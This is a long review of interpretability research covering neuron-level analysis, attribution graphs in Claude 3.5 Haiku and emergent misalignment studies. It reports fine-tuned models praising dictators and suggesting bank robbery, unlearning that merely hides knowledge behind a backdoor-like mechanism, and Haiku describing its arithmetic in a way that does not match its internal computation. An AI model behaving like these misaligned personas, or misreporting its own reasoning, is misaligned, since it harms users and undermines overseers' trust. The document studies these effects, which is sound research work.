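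Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, compare the field with a neuroscience experiment in which a standard analysis found signs of social emotion in the brain scan of a dead fish. They list sparse autoencoders among the methods that can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. In work they cite, dictionaries from random transformers had interpretability scores similar to those from trained ones. Even a random network turns the same word into similar activations each time, so a unit can fire reliably on a word and be given a sensible name although the network has learned nothing. Some units in trained networks clearly reflect something learned, but an average interpretability score cannot show which. Méloux and colleagues want researchers to test each finding against an explicit alternative, the simplest being a random network.

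### What defenders of the dictionaries reply

One reply is that these tests used the dictionaries for the wrong job. If an engineer already knows the concept and has labelled examples, a method that learns from the labels should do better. Kenny Peng and colleagues argued in 2025 that dictionaries are better for discovering concepts nobody had thought to look for. A probe for harmful intent, for example, cannot reveal other concepts the model represents. The reply is reasonable, but it concedes a lot, because a discovered unit is a hypothesis about the model that someone has to confirm by other means.

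Dana Arad, Aaron Mueller and Yonatan Belinkov responded more directly to the poor steering results, also in 2025. They gave each unit one score for how well it matches patterns in the input and another for how clearly it changes the output, and found that few units score high on both. When they discarded the units with little effect on the output, steering improved two- to threefold and came close to methods that learn from labelled examples. AxBench had chosen units by descriptions of the inputs that activate them, which is a poor way to find units that have the intended effect on the output.

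Xiangchen Song and colleagues showed that reproducibility depends heavily on the choice of design. With suitable settings, matched units from two training runs had an average similarity of 0.80, where 1 means identical directions. This is better than a 30% overlap, although the two measures are different.

Dictionaries also remain in wide use. Neuronpedia, a site where researchers publish and browse them, hosts dictionaries for models as recent as Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, and Qwen Scope, a set from Qwen's developer, Alibaba. Researchers have used units of this general kind to graph how Claude 3.5 Haiku reaches individual answers and to find "persona" features behind misaligned behaviour. The evidence in those studies comes from interventions on the model, not from the units' names.

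Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that circuits made of MLP neurons can be as small as circuits made of dictionary units. Around a hundred neurons were enough to control whether the model made a verb agree with its subject. This removes one of the main practical arguments for dictionaries, that neurons would make every circuit unmanageably large. Neurons are also part of the model itself, so two analysts studying the same network work with the same neurons, whatever random seed they use, and a circuit of neurons contains no reconstruction error.

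### Another look at the cat and the car

In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, now at the interpretability company Goodfire, withdrew his earlier conclusion. His essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that researchers had misread the famous examples and that a network's own neurons are interpretable building blocks. Goodfire had itself published a sparse autoencoder for a large Llama model.

The Chinese news report *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* (高, 2026) describes new evidence on InceptionV1. Earlier researchers had interpreted a neuron by having an algorithm generate the image that activated it most. The training pictures contained many cats and dogs, so the algorithm tended to add whiskers and fur whatever the neuron detected. Cammarata's team kept the generated images closer to the way real images activate the neuron, and also looked at what makes its activation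 most strongly negative. On this evidence, the cat-and-car neuron detects a V shape. Foxes' pointed faces, flames and the spray from a fireboat also activate it, while round faces, balls and wheels make its activation negative.

*Zoom In* described a car feature that was passed into supposed dog neurons and hidden among them for later layers to read back out. Those neurons turned out to detect objects that face the camera and look the same on both sides. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination of neurons, and that he knows of no other published circuit of this kind.

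He attributes the rest of the mess in InceptionV1 to its architecture, which overloaded the later layers. With the same size and training data but later architectural improvements, he finds 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original. He trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Small versions had a single neuron that covered many kinds of car, while large ones had neurons for particular kinds.

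Cammarata tested superposition directly by cutting one early layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and retraining the network. Each of the ten neurons was still interpretable, but broader. One responded to curves and rings in general and replaced ten detectors for curves at different angles. If networks combine unrelated features when they have too few neurons, these ten should have responded to mixtures of unrelated features.

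This is good evidence that a shortage of neurons does not have to make each one incoherent. It doesn't rule out superposition, because that hypothesis is about combinations of neurons. Ten neurons that each look sensible could still carry further information in their joint activity, which examining them one by one would not reveal. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, Cammarata accepts that it is still an open question how much combinations of neurons matter.

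### Ninety per cent of poles

Cammarata estimates that in Qwen3-32B, an open language model from Alibaba, about 90% of the neuron poles do one main job, though many of these also respond a little to related things. He puts the share with two related jobs at around 7%, and cannot yet explain the remaining 2–4%.

A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation. The neurons in recent language models are more complicated than the simple kind that replaces negative numbers with zero. Each computes two numbers from the residual stream, a gate g and a value u, and its activation is

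a = SiLU(g) × u, where SiLU(g) = g / (1 + e⁻ᵍ).

SiLU(g) is close to g when g is large and close to zero when g is very negative. With g = 4 and u = 2, the activation a is about 7.9. With g = 4 and u = −2, it is about −7.9. With g = −4, it is small for either value of u. The neuron then adds a × w to the residual stream, where w is a fixed vector. The sign of a determines whether the stream moves along w or in the opposite direction, so the neuron's positive and negative poles can have different triggers and opposite effects. The neuron that adds "John" does so only when its activation is negative.

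Counting poles makes neurons seem somewhat easier to explain than counting whole neurons would. A neuron with one role at each pole counts as two successes, even though it has two roles. And if 90% of poles have one main role, and a neuron's two poles are independent of each other, both poles have one main role in only about 81% of neurons.

The estimate also depends on what counts as one job. Cammarata acknowledges this, calls the audits preliminary, and treats the number as a rough guide, which he included because early readers felt lost without one. The estimate depends heavily on how many of the weak activations the analyst examines. A neuron for the Titanic, for example, responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Some of its firings seemed unrelated but came just before the word "boat", which the neuron was helping to predict. The team's tool had missed this because it looked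 only at the text before each firing.

According to Cammarata, the main source of remaining polysemanticity is "recursive generalization". During training, a neuron first responds to one thing, then to related things, then to things related to those. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". The pairing of "iy" and "do it yourself" would seem arbitrary to someone who saw only the trained neuron and had not followed the two small steps between them.

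If Cammarata is right, the combinations of topics that a neuron responds to are not arbitrary, and an analyst can hope to make sense of a neuron without first untangling the network. But with enough intermediate steps, a person can link almost any two topics, so finding a link does little to explain why this neuron responds to this pair. In Ayonrinde and Jaburi's terms, such an explanation is easy to vary. Versions of the network saved during training provide a proper test, because if the idea is right, the neuron should respond to "iy" first, then "diy", then "do it yourself". Cammarata reports that the pattern holds wherever he has watched neurons develop. A stronger test would be to predict which topics a neuron early in training will respond to next, and compare the predictions with those for a randomly chosen neuron.

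### Predicting when a neuron fires

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, November 2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each of its layers contains many separate MLPs, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. For each token, the team kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts and set the other 92.2% to zero. This raised the model's loss by 2.9%.

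Tigges and colleagues then traced which earlier neurons drove each neuron's strong activations and which later neurons used its output, and grouped the activations into "modes" by these connections. Most neurons had one mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest. A neuron for Colorado, for instance, has a rare second mode for tornadoes. These modes are a better basis for naming a neuron than a list of passages, because they include the neuron's effects. The researchers still found some neurons that were truly polysemantic.

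Finally, AI agents experimented on the neurons and wrote descriptions of them, which the team tested in three ways.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| A judge model reads the description and decides whether the neuron fires in a passage or whether the passage is random text | 95% correct |
| Replace the neuron's strong activations with values simulated from the description | Undoes 73% of the damage from ablating the neuron, as a share of the damage that could be undone |
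| Write new text meant to activate the neuron | Stronger activation than anywhere in a corpus of 10 billion tokens |

The 95% result is less impressive than it sounds, because random text rarely has anything to do with Colorado and even a vague description would do well. Passages about Utah would be a harder test. The simulation test is more informative because it feeds the description's predictions back into the model and measures whether the model still works, but it is limited to strong activations. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* suggests that the strength of an activation also carries meaning. Even neurons that matter greatly for one concept respond to others, but each concept tends to produce its own range of values, with little overlap. A description that only separates firing from not firing would miss these differences.

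All three tests concern the behaviour of neurons. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) proposes testing explanations against the model's behaviour instead. An explanation should help someone predict what the model will do better than they could by reading the prompt. Knowing that the Colorado neuron fires on a text about Denver adds very little for someone who can see the word "Denver". The post therefore suggests using unfamiliar material, where guessing is hard, such as jailbreaks, strings of nonsense, or sequences with a new rule that the model has to learn from the prompt.

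### How many neurons one prediction needs

The sparsity result of Tigges and colleagues came from a single model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the measurement on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. It allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss and measured how many neurons each model had to keep on each token.

| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
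|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed still rose twentyfold.

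The study also found that the 7.8% figure depends on Tigges and colleagues' decision to exclude one expert that processes every token. With that expert included, their procedure keeps about 18% of the active neurons, though only 12% are needed if all the neurons are ranked together. In two other mixture-of-experts models, part of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router, because an expert that receives only similar tokens will contain neurons that fire on only a few kinds of token. Grouping the tokens with a standard clustering method produced nearly the same effect. The study did not repeat this check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends less on what the token is.

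None of this contradicts the estimate that 90% of poles have one main job, because a model could use 286,000 neurons on a token and each could have a good name. inneratom-ai plans to study that claim separately. But the rising count means that, to account for one predicted word in the largest Gemma 3 model to within 2.9% of the average loss, an analyst would have to add up hundreds of thousands of named contributions. The task may be easier than this suggests, since most of those neurons probably do general work that has little to do with the choice between two particular words, and Arora and colleagues controlled one such choice with about a hundred. It may also be harder, because by Bushnaq's argument about loss, a 2.9% rise can mean a substantial loss of ability in a good model.

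Other researchers were sceptical of the essay from the start. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considered it little more than a hunch that made none of the underlying problems easier. Tigges and colleagues have since answered the charge that it was a hunch with measurements. Potts's other criticism still holds if the underlying problem is to work out what hundreds of thousands of neurons compute together. According to *Media Monitor*, Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of the best models' workings, and thought the essay gave the public an unrealistic picture. Nanda found it interesting but didn't think it changed the outlook much.

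Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% could both be true, despite seeming contradictory, because they measure different things. Hilton's number is an estimate of how much of a model's working people understand, while Cammarata's is an estimate of how many of its parts have a main job that people can state. Someone could know the main job of nearly every part and still be unable to explain why the model produced a particular output. Both numbers also depend heavily on definitions, Hilton's on that of "understand" and Cammarata's on that of "one job".

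### Using neurons to detect and steer

A neuron always adds a multiple of the same vector to the residual stream. Jasmine Shone, working in Anthropic's fellowship programme, and Lisa Dunlap of Anthropic studied what that vector contributes to the model's prediction. They found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. A neuron that fires on unrelated inputs may therefore have a single role in the output, as the one for "John" does.

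Shone and Dunlap's other results address the remaining reasons for abandoning neurons as units of explanation. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the network, so a neuron in layer 10 and one in layer 20 encode meaning in much the same way. Facts do seem to be distributed across neurons, since they usually had to change many neurons before the model got a fact wrong. But those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so the set can be interpreted even though no single neuron stores the answer.

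*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* repeats for neurons the kind of comparison that had gone badly for dictionaries. An AI agent or a simple search chose neurons without labelled examples, based on what makes them fire and what they add to the output. As detectors of harmful text, these neurons generally beat searches for keywords or similar passages, which need only the text. They usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples, as dictionary units had. The neurons therefore improved on one black-box method, but a language model that reads the text and judges it would be harder to beat.

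Steering worked better, and adding a neuron's output vector to the residual stream changed the model's behaviour about as well as adding vectors learned from examples by other methods. This fits Arad, Mueller and Belinkov's finding that units steer well if researchers choose them for their effect on the output. As with other steering, the model may not use that neuron when it produces the same behaviour without steering.

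Shone and Dunlap came closest to explaining a model's behaviour when they compared networks before and after further training. The additional training mostly reused functions that neurons already had, and comparing each neuron with its earlier version helped an auditor find behaviours that the training had hidden. They also examined "unlearning", which is training meant to make a model forget dangerous knowledge, in this case of cyberattacks. After unlearning, a model answers test questions on the subject badly, whether the knowledge is gone or the model has only stopped giving it. From the neurons, they inferred that most of the methods tested had hidden the knowledge behind something like a backdoor, a mechanism that changes the model's answers when it detects certain inputs. If so, disabling the mechanism should bring the knowledge back, which anyone can check without looking at neurons.

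## Attribution graphs in Claude 3.5 Haiku: tracing single answers in a production model

In two companion papers in March 2025, Anthropic tried to explain how a model's units combine to produce a particular answer. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes how to build an attribution graph, a diagram of the units that contributed to one output and how strongly they influenced one another. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024.

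One of the simplest prompts requires the capital of the state containing Dallas, and Haiku answers "Austin". The model would give the same answer whether it first worked out that the state is Texas or relied on a memorised link between Dallas and Austin.

### Building the graph

The researchers begin by training a more readable substitute for the model's MLPs. A sparse autoencoder rebuilds activations from themselves, but a transcoder reads an MLP's input and predicts its output, so it can take the MLP's place. Ameisen and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its units reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. If x_ℓ is the stream at layer ℓ, the units' activations and the predicted MLP output are

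a_ℓ = JumpReLU(E_ℓ x_ℓ)

ŷ_ℓ = D_(1→ℓ) a_1 + D_(2→ℓ) a_2 + … + D_(ℓ→ℓ) a_ℓ

where E and D are learned matrices and JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero. Training reduces the squared difference between ŷ_ℓ and the real output, with a sparsity penalty as in a sparse autoencoder. The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million units, about 235 of them active on an average token, and a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7%.

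Errors in one layer change the input to the next, so a model that runs entirely on the substitute drifts from the original. The team measured this in an 18-layer research model, using prompts that the original answered correctly but without high confidence. The best substitute predicted the same next token as the original on only half of these prompts.

The researchers therefore correct the substitute model for each prompt by adding an error term at every layer and token position. This term is the difference between the real MLP output and the predicted one. The corrected model then gives exactly the original output on that prompt. This match isn't evidence that the explanation is right, because the error terms would produce it even if the transcoder were useless. An error term also has no known meaning or cause, so an analyst can't trace a path back beyond it. In one example, Haiku refused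 a request for malware after the request had been written in scrambled letters. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, and the team could not trace what had triggered the refusal.

The researchers also fix the attention weights and the network's internal scaling factors at their values from the original run. One unit's direct effect on another is then its activation multiplied by a constant. For example, if a "Texas" unit has an activation of 2 and its connection to a "say Austin" unit has a weight of 0.6, it contributes 1.2 to that unit's input. The contributions from all units, error terms and input tokens add up to a unit's total input, which determines whether it fires.

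Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so the graph needs pruning. Ameisen and colleagues ignore the signs of the contributions and convert each node's inputs into shares that sum to one. If the matrix A holds these shares, the influence along paths of every length is

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. Suppose "Texas" supplies half the input to "say Austin", which supplies 40% of the input to the answer's logit. That path has a strength of 0.2, and a direct connection with a share of 0.1 would raise the total influence to 0.3. By default, the researchers keep the nodes that account for roughly 80% of the influence on the output. This typically removes nine-tenths of the nodes and loses about 20% of the behaviour explained.

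Finally, a person sorts the remaining units into labelled groups. This takes judgement, because the transcoder often splits one role among many units. The team found twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during", but no single unit was active on all twelve. For the Dallas prompt, the grouped graph has one path from Dallas to Texas to Austin and another directly from Dallas to Austin, so Haiku seems to use both reasoning and a shortcut.

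All of this describes the corrected substitute, so the researchers tested it by intervening in the original model. When they suppressed the "Texas" units and activated "California" units taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, Haiku answered "Sacramento". Changes in the output are the most informative results, because suppressing a unit is almost certain to weaken the units it feeds directly. The experiment holds attention fixed and applies the same linear connections as the graph. The tests are also fairly easy to pass, since the team usually tried several layers and reported the one with the largest effect.

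### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

A model could write the second line of a couplet without planning and pick a rhyme only when it reaches the end, or it could pick the rhyming word first and write a line that ends with it. Lindsey and colleagues expected the first. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

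The graph for "rabbit" led back to the line break, where units for the rhyming sound had activated units for "rabbit" and "habit" before Haiku wrote any of the second line. A separate graph for the word "like" showed the "rabbit" units promoting comparisons, which suggests that the chosen ending also shaped the words before it.

To test this, the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" units and activated a "green" unit from another poem at each token position in turn. The change affected the final word only when they made it at the line break. When they suppressed "rabbit" and let Haiku rewrite the line, it could produce one that ended naturally in "habit". In a random sample of 25 poems, activating a "rabbit" or "green" unit made the line end with that word 70% of the time.

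Suppression is better evidence than the test on 25 poems that Haiku had planned its couplet, because it removed something the model was already using. The test shows that a unit at the line break can control how a poem ends, but not that Haiku had planned the endings of those poems. This control was strong enough to override the rhyme. For example, Haiku followed a line ending in "light" with "Upon the meadow's verdant green."

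Lindsey and colleagues found units for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either the transcoder lacked the right units for the rest, or Haiku does not always plan.

### Adding 36 and 59

Haiku answered all of the team's two-digit addition prompts correctly. The graph for 36 + 59 shows several calculations running in parallel. Some units estimate the size of the answer by combining a number near 36 with one near 60 to get a sum near 92. Others compute the last digit. One of these fires when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and it promotes answers ending in 5. The estimate and the last digit together give 95.

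Ameisen and colleagues call the unit for 6 and 9 a "lookup table" feature, because it acts like an entry in a memorised addition table. They also show why the network needs an intermediate step of this kind. Suppose a unit fires when f(a) + g(b) is positive, where f and g are the contributions of the two numbers. Then

[f(1) + g(4)] + [f(2) + g(3)] = [f(1) + g(3)] + [f(2) + g(4)].

If the unit fires for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, the left side is positive, so it must also fire for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. So no unit can detect "the sum is 5" directly from the two numbers.

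The team tested the graph by reversing the activations of different groups of units.

| Units suppressed | Haiku's answer |
|---|---|
| A number ending in 6 | 98 |
| A number ending in 9 | 91 |
| One number ending in 6 and the other in 9 | Spread over a range of 5 |
| A sum ending in 95 | Spread over a wider range |

The answer 98 fits the explanation well, because the estimate of the size stayed the same and only the last digit changed. The sum 9 + 9 also ends in 8. By the same reasoning, suppressing the 9 should have given 92, from 6 + 6, but Haiku answered 91. The graph predicted which part of the answer would change, but not always the exact digit.

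When the researchers asked Haiku how it got 95, it wrote that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and then added the tens. But the graph for its answer in that conversation contained the same units as before. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that Haiku learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, separately from learning to add. The graph is good evidence that Haiku's description leaves out much of what happened, but it does not completely rule out a carrying step, which could be hidden in the error terms.

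The unit for 6 and 9 also fired in texts that do not look like arithmetic. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it helped Haiku predict the year of publication, 1995, which is 1959 plus 36. When the researchers replaced it with a unit for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. Someone studying only outputs would have had little reason to connect citations with addition.

### Where the graphs fail

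Lindsey and colleagues say the graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases, which they describe as "existence proofs", come from those successes, and even in these the explanation covers only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved.

Many failures occur because the method holds attention fixed, so the graph can show what information moved between tokens but not why the model attended to one token rather than another. On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traced the answer "B" to a unit that fires on tokens after "(b)", but did not show how Haiku computed that 1945 was the right year. The method also misses the mechanism of induction heads. When a text repeats "Aunt Sally", the graph connects the two occurrences of "Sally" but omits the match on "Aunt" that explains the connection. In July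 2025 Anthropic published a method that explains attention through interactions between units and adds the result to the graphs.

Pruning also loses information. On one test prompt, reducing the graph from 236 nodes to 55 lowered its completeness score from 0.87 to 0.70. The score measures how much of the important nodes' input comes from nodes still in the graph rather than from error terms or pruned parts. A graph normally shows only active units, so it can miss cases where the model's answer depended on a unit staying inactive.

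### Looking for the rhyme plan in open models

Nobody outside Anthropic has checked the rhyme experiment from start to finish, because both Haiku and its transcoder are private. Other researchers have had to use open models. Anthropic released tools for this, and EleutherAI and Goodfire built their own versions. Researchers from several of these organisations report in a joint review, introduced by Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath, that the replications reproduced many of the original findings, with some uninterpretable or missing parts. Some of the contributors had also worked on the original papers, so the review is not fully independent.

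The rhyme plan has been harder to find in smaller models. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) tested five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. It counts a model as planning only if an internal representation causes the model both to produce a particular later word (forward planning) and to write earlier words that suit that word (backward planning).

Some of their prompts required planning only one word ahead. After "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to write "an" before it can write "accountant". The smallest models always chose "a", and only the largest reliably chose "an" when it was right. In the models that could do the task, suppressing the units for the planned word made "an" less likely. Amplifying such units corrected many errors, even in the middle-sized models.

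In couplets, by contrast, the larger models began the second line with little planning. Near the end of that line, they attended back to the end of the first line and retrieved the rhyming sound. When Hanna and Ameisen replaced that sound with another, the larger models produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, but the words leading up to it suited the new rhyme no better than the original words did. The models therefore planned forward, but showed no strong backward planning of the kind seen in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

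*Where's the Plan?* (2026) trained probes to predict the rhyming word from different positions. Within the Qwen3 and Llama-3 families, probes at the line break clearly outperformed those at later positions only in the largest models. This fits the idea that planning grows with scale, although a probe cannot show that the model uses the information the probe detects.

Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, intervened at the line break in four models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. In one experiment on Gemma 2 2B, activating a unit for a new rhyme made the unit's word the first word of the next line in 703 of 720 samples, but the line did not end on the new rhyme. Jacopin searched for units that promote rhyming words, so the search might have missed units that represent a plan.

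A further test avoided this problem by not using a transcoder. Jacopin replaced Gemma's entire activation at the line break, in every layer, with the one from a nearly identical poem whose previous line ended in a different sound. The rhyme changed in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This result would be expected if Gemma, like the Qwen models, retrieves the rhyme from the previous line only when the rhyme is needed.

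Jacopin treats these results as a limit on how far the Haiku finding generalises, not as a refutation, since Haiku is much larger. But the experiments also show that the choice of unit can greatly change the result. In one small model, activating a different unit for the same purpose changed the effect from 3.5 times the baseline probability to 33,860 times, though the probability was still below 1%. Anthropic tested different token positions on one poem with a hand-picked "green" unit, and did not state in the paper how strongly it activated the unit. The finding that only the line break matters would be more convincing if it held across more poems and units.

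### Whether the substitute works like the model

A transcoder can predict an MLP's outputs accurately while computing them in another way. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge this and measured the divergence. On 20 prompts, the influence of one unit on another in the graph had a correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of ablating the first unit. They also made the same changes inside the original model and the corrected substitute, and one layer later the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean identical directions). The differences grew considerably over further layers, so a graph is more reliable about short chains of influence than about long ones.

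Some of the difference comes from the design of cross-layer transcoders. For an analogy that pairs Zagreb with Croatia and asks about Copenhagen, a graph built with a separate transcoder for each layer showed a seven-step chain of Copenhagen units. The cross-layer version reduced the chain to units in the first layer. This makes the graph easier to read but hides a process in which units for Copenhagen and Denmark strengthen each other from layer to layer. If that process also occurs in the original model, the simpler graph is wrong about how the model reaches the answer.

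Addition raises a similar problem. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that language models represent numbers on a helix and add them by a method like the Clock in small networks. The graphs show lookup tables instead. According to Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath's review, transcoders can "shatter" such geometric structures because their training rewards them for preserving information but not shape. Ameisen and colleagues see the two accounts as complementary, with the units showing more and less precise versions of the same method. Some units, such as one for answers beginning with 95, don't fit their description in terms of waves, but they concede that transcoder units may not be the simplest way to divide up the computation. The lookup tables may be enough to explain one sum, but finding a rule that covers all sums would probably require the geometry as well.

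Anthropic's July 2025 work also included a new kind of transcoder, built from a sparse mixture of linear transforms, and a toy model of how transcoders become unfaithful. Building the graphs from neurons instead would avoid the instability of learned dictionaries, but in Ameisen and colleagues' tests, neurons gave less readable graphs than transcoders did.

### From one prompt to a general behaviour

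The joint review describes attribution graphs as "execution traces". A graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but not directly how it adds numbers in general. A successful intervention is good evidence that the model used the mechanism on that prompt, but estimating how often the model uses it requires a sample of prompts chosen regardless of how readable their graphs are.

Ameisen and colleagues examined the connections among all the units that were active on at least 10 of 10,000 sums, and found the same general pattern as in 36 + 59. This worked because the sums activate a limited set of units. Across all kinds of text, many of the strongest connections join units that are never active together, so those connections have no effect on the model's answers.

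A graph can also lead to a behavioural test. In one conversation, a user asked Haiku for a calculation that involved multiplying cos(23423) by 5, and suggested that the answer was 4. Haiku gave the cosine as 0.8, and the graph indicated that it got this number by dividing 4 by 5. If so, suggesting a different answer should change Haiku's answer, and it consistently did. The behaviour was therefore not limited to one suggested answer, though the test covered only one calculation. The researchers also had a clear idea of what they would find, so the example does not show that a graph would uncover such reasoning when nobody suspects it.

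It is much harder to use these graphs to show that a model lacks a dangerous mechanism. Lindsey and colleagues write that finding no problem with their methods would justify only a "very modest update" towards thinking a model is safe, because there would be a significant chance that they had missed one.

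## Emergent misalignment: a behaviour found by testing, then traced inside the model

Research on emergent misalignment started from a general change in behaviour, rather than from one answer to one prompt as an attribution graph does. Researchers found the change by testing and later traced it inside the model. Emergent misalignment occurs when fine-tuning a language model on a narrow set of bad examples makes it behave badly on unrelated topics. (Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model, usually on a small dataset.) Jan Betley and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025 with GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models.

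### Insecure code and unrelated questions

Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python programs, each answered with code containing a security flaw. They then asked the model open-ended questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Some of its answers praised dictators or recommended crimes. A second language model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. To exclude gibberish, the researchers counted an answer as misaligned only if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence.

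The rate depended heavily on the questions. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, reports a rate of 20% on eight questions the team had selected, but 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance.

In a control experiment, the requests explained that the insecure code was for a security course, and most of the misalignment disappeared. The flawed code alone was therefore not enough to cause it, and the apparent intent behind the code seemed to matter. The effect also differs from a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safety training. As *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) points out, an emergently misaligned model can still refuse directly harmful requests.

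Further behavioural tests showed that code was not essential. In the OpenAI study *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. Every set of wrong advice caused misalignment, and the matching sets of correct advice did not. For example, when someone needed money quickly, the model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. Wrong advice also caused misalignment in a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training, so the loss of that training can't be the whole explanation.

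Low rates of misalignment are hard to interpret. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, rescored the same answers with different judges and thresholds and got rates from 3.7% to 12.9%. When they fine-tuned a small Llama model on odd but harmless data expressing unpopular tastes in art and music, 5.9% of its coherent answers counted as misaligned. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) warns that a single rate can also conflate misalignment with a loss of ability.

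These problems also affect the security-course control. Nadaf repeated the control on a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, where insecure code led to 1.8–5.2% misaligned answers and the educational version led to 4.5–8.0%. So the role of intent may be specific to some models, or too small to measure in this one.

### Features that changed during training

Wang and colleagues looked for the cause by comparing GPT-4o's features before and after fine-tuning. They used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million units, trained on activations from the middle of the model, and proceeded in three steps:

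1. Run both versions of the model on 44 test prompts and find the 1,000 units whose average activation rose most.
2. Steer the original model with each of these units, and keep the ten that cause the most misalignment while leaving at least 90% of answers coherent.
3. Read the texts that activate each of the ten most strongly, to work out what it represents.

The unit with the strongest effect responded to toxic speech by morally dubious characters, and to jailbreaks that ask a model to play a role. The team called it the "toxic persona" feature. Steering towards it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and steering away from it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned versions. Several of the other nine units responded to sarcasm.

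The team proposes that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character during its original training. Fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the characters who would give such advice, because this makes the training answers more likely. Those characters also lie, threaten and break the law, so the model's behaviour changes on other topics too. Some of the evidence came from outputs alone. A reasoning model that the team rewarded for wrong answers sometimes mentioned playing a "bad boy persona" in its written reasoning.

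*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) repeated the analysis on four open models. In Gemma 3 27B, steering with one feature that responds to requests for an "uncensored" or "evil" assistant produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning on bad advice. Steering in the opposite direction reduced the rate to about 1% in some misaligned models. Steering with randomly chosen features from the same lists almost never caused coherent misalignment, so steering in general does not explain the effect.

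The replication also showed that the steering test was needed to identify which features caused misalignment. Most of the features that changed during fine-tuning had no apparent connection with alignment. The researchers picked about 30 candidates per model by reading descriptions, and only a fifth of them caused misalignment. How much a feature had changed did not predict how well it steered.

No single feature accounts for the whole behaviour. Wang and colleagues found that the toxic persona feature made GPT-4o recommend more illegal acts but did not increase its factual errors, while one of the sarcasm features did. None of the fine-tuned models showed the same mixture of bad behaviours that any one feature produced.

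### A shared direction, and where it stops being shared

Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues found a simpler handle on the behaviour in 2025, without a sparse autoencoder. They took the average activation on a fine-tuned model's misaligned answers and subtracted the average on its aligned answers. If u is the resulting direction, scaled to length 1, then ablating it replaces each activation x with

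x′ = x − (x · u)u,

which removes whatever x contains along u and leaves the rest alone. Models fine-tuned on different bad advice had very similar directions, with cosine similarities mostly above 0.8. A direction from one model could also suppress misalignment in another.

In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) looked for the parts of the model that produce the misalignment direction. They fine-tuned three copies of a small Qwen model, each on different bad advice. For each copy, they found the five attention heads that did most to push activations along its misalignment direction. Three of the five were the same in every copy. They then replaced the outputs of a copy's five heads with those from the original model while the copy wrote its answers.

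| Fine-tuned on | Misaligned answers, no change | Five chosen heads replaced | Random heads in the same layers replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
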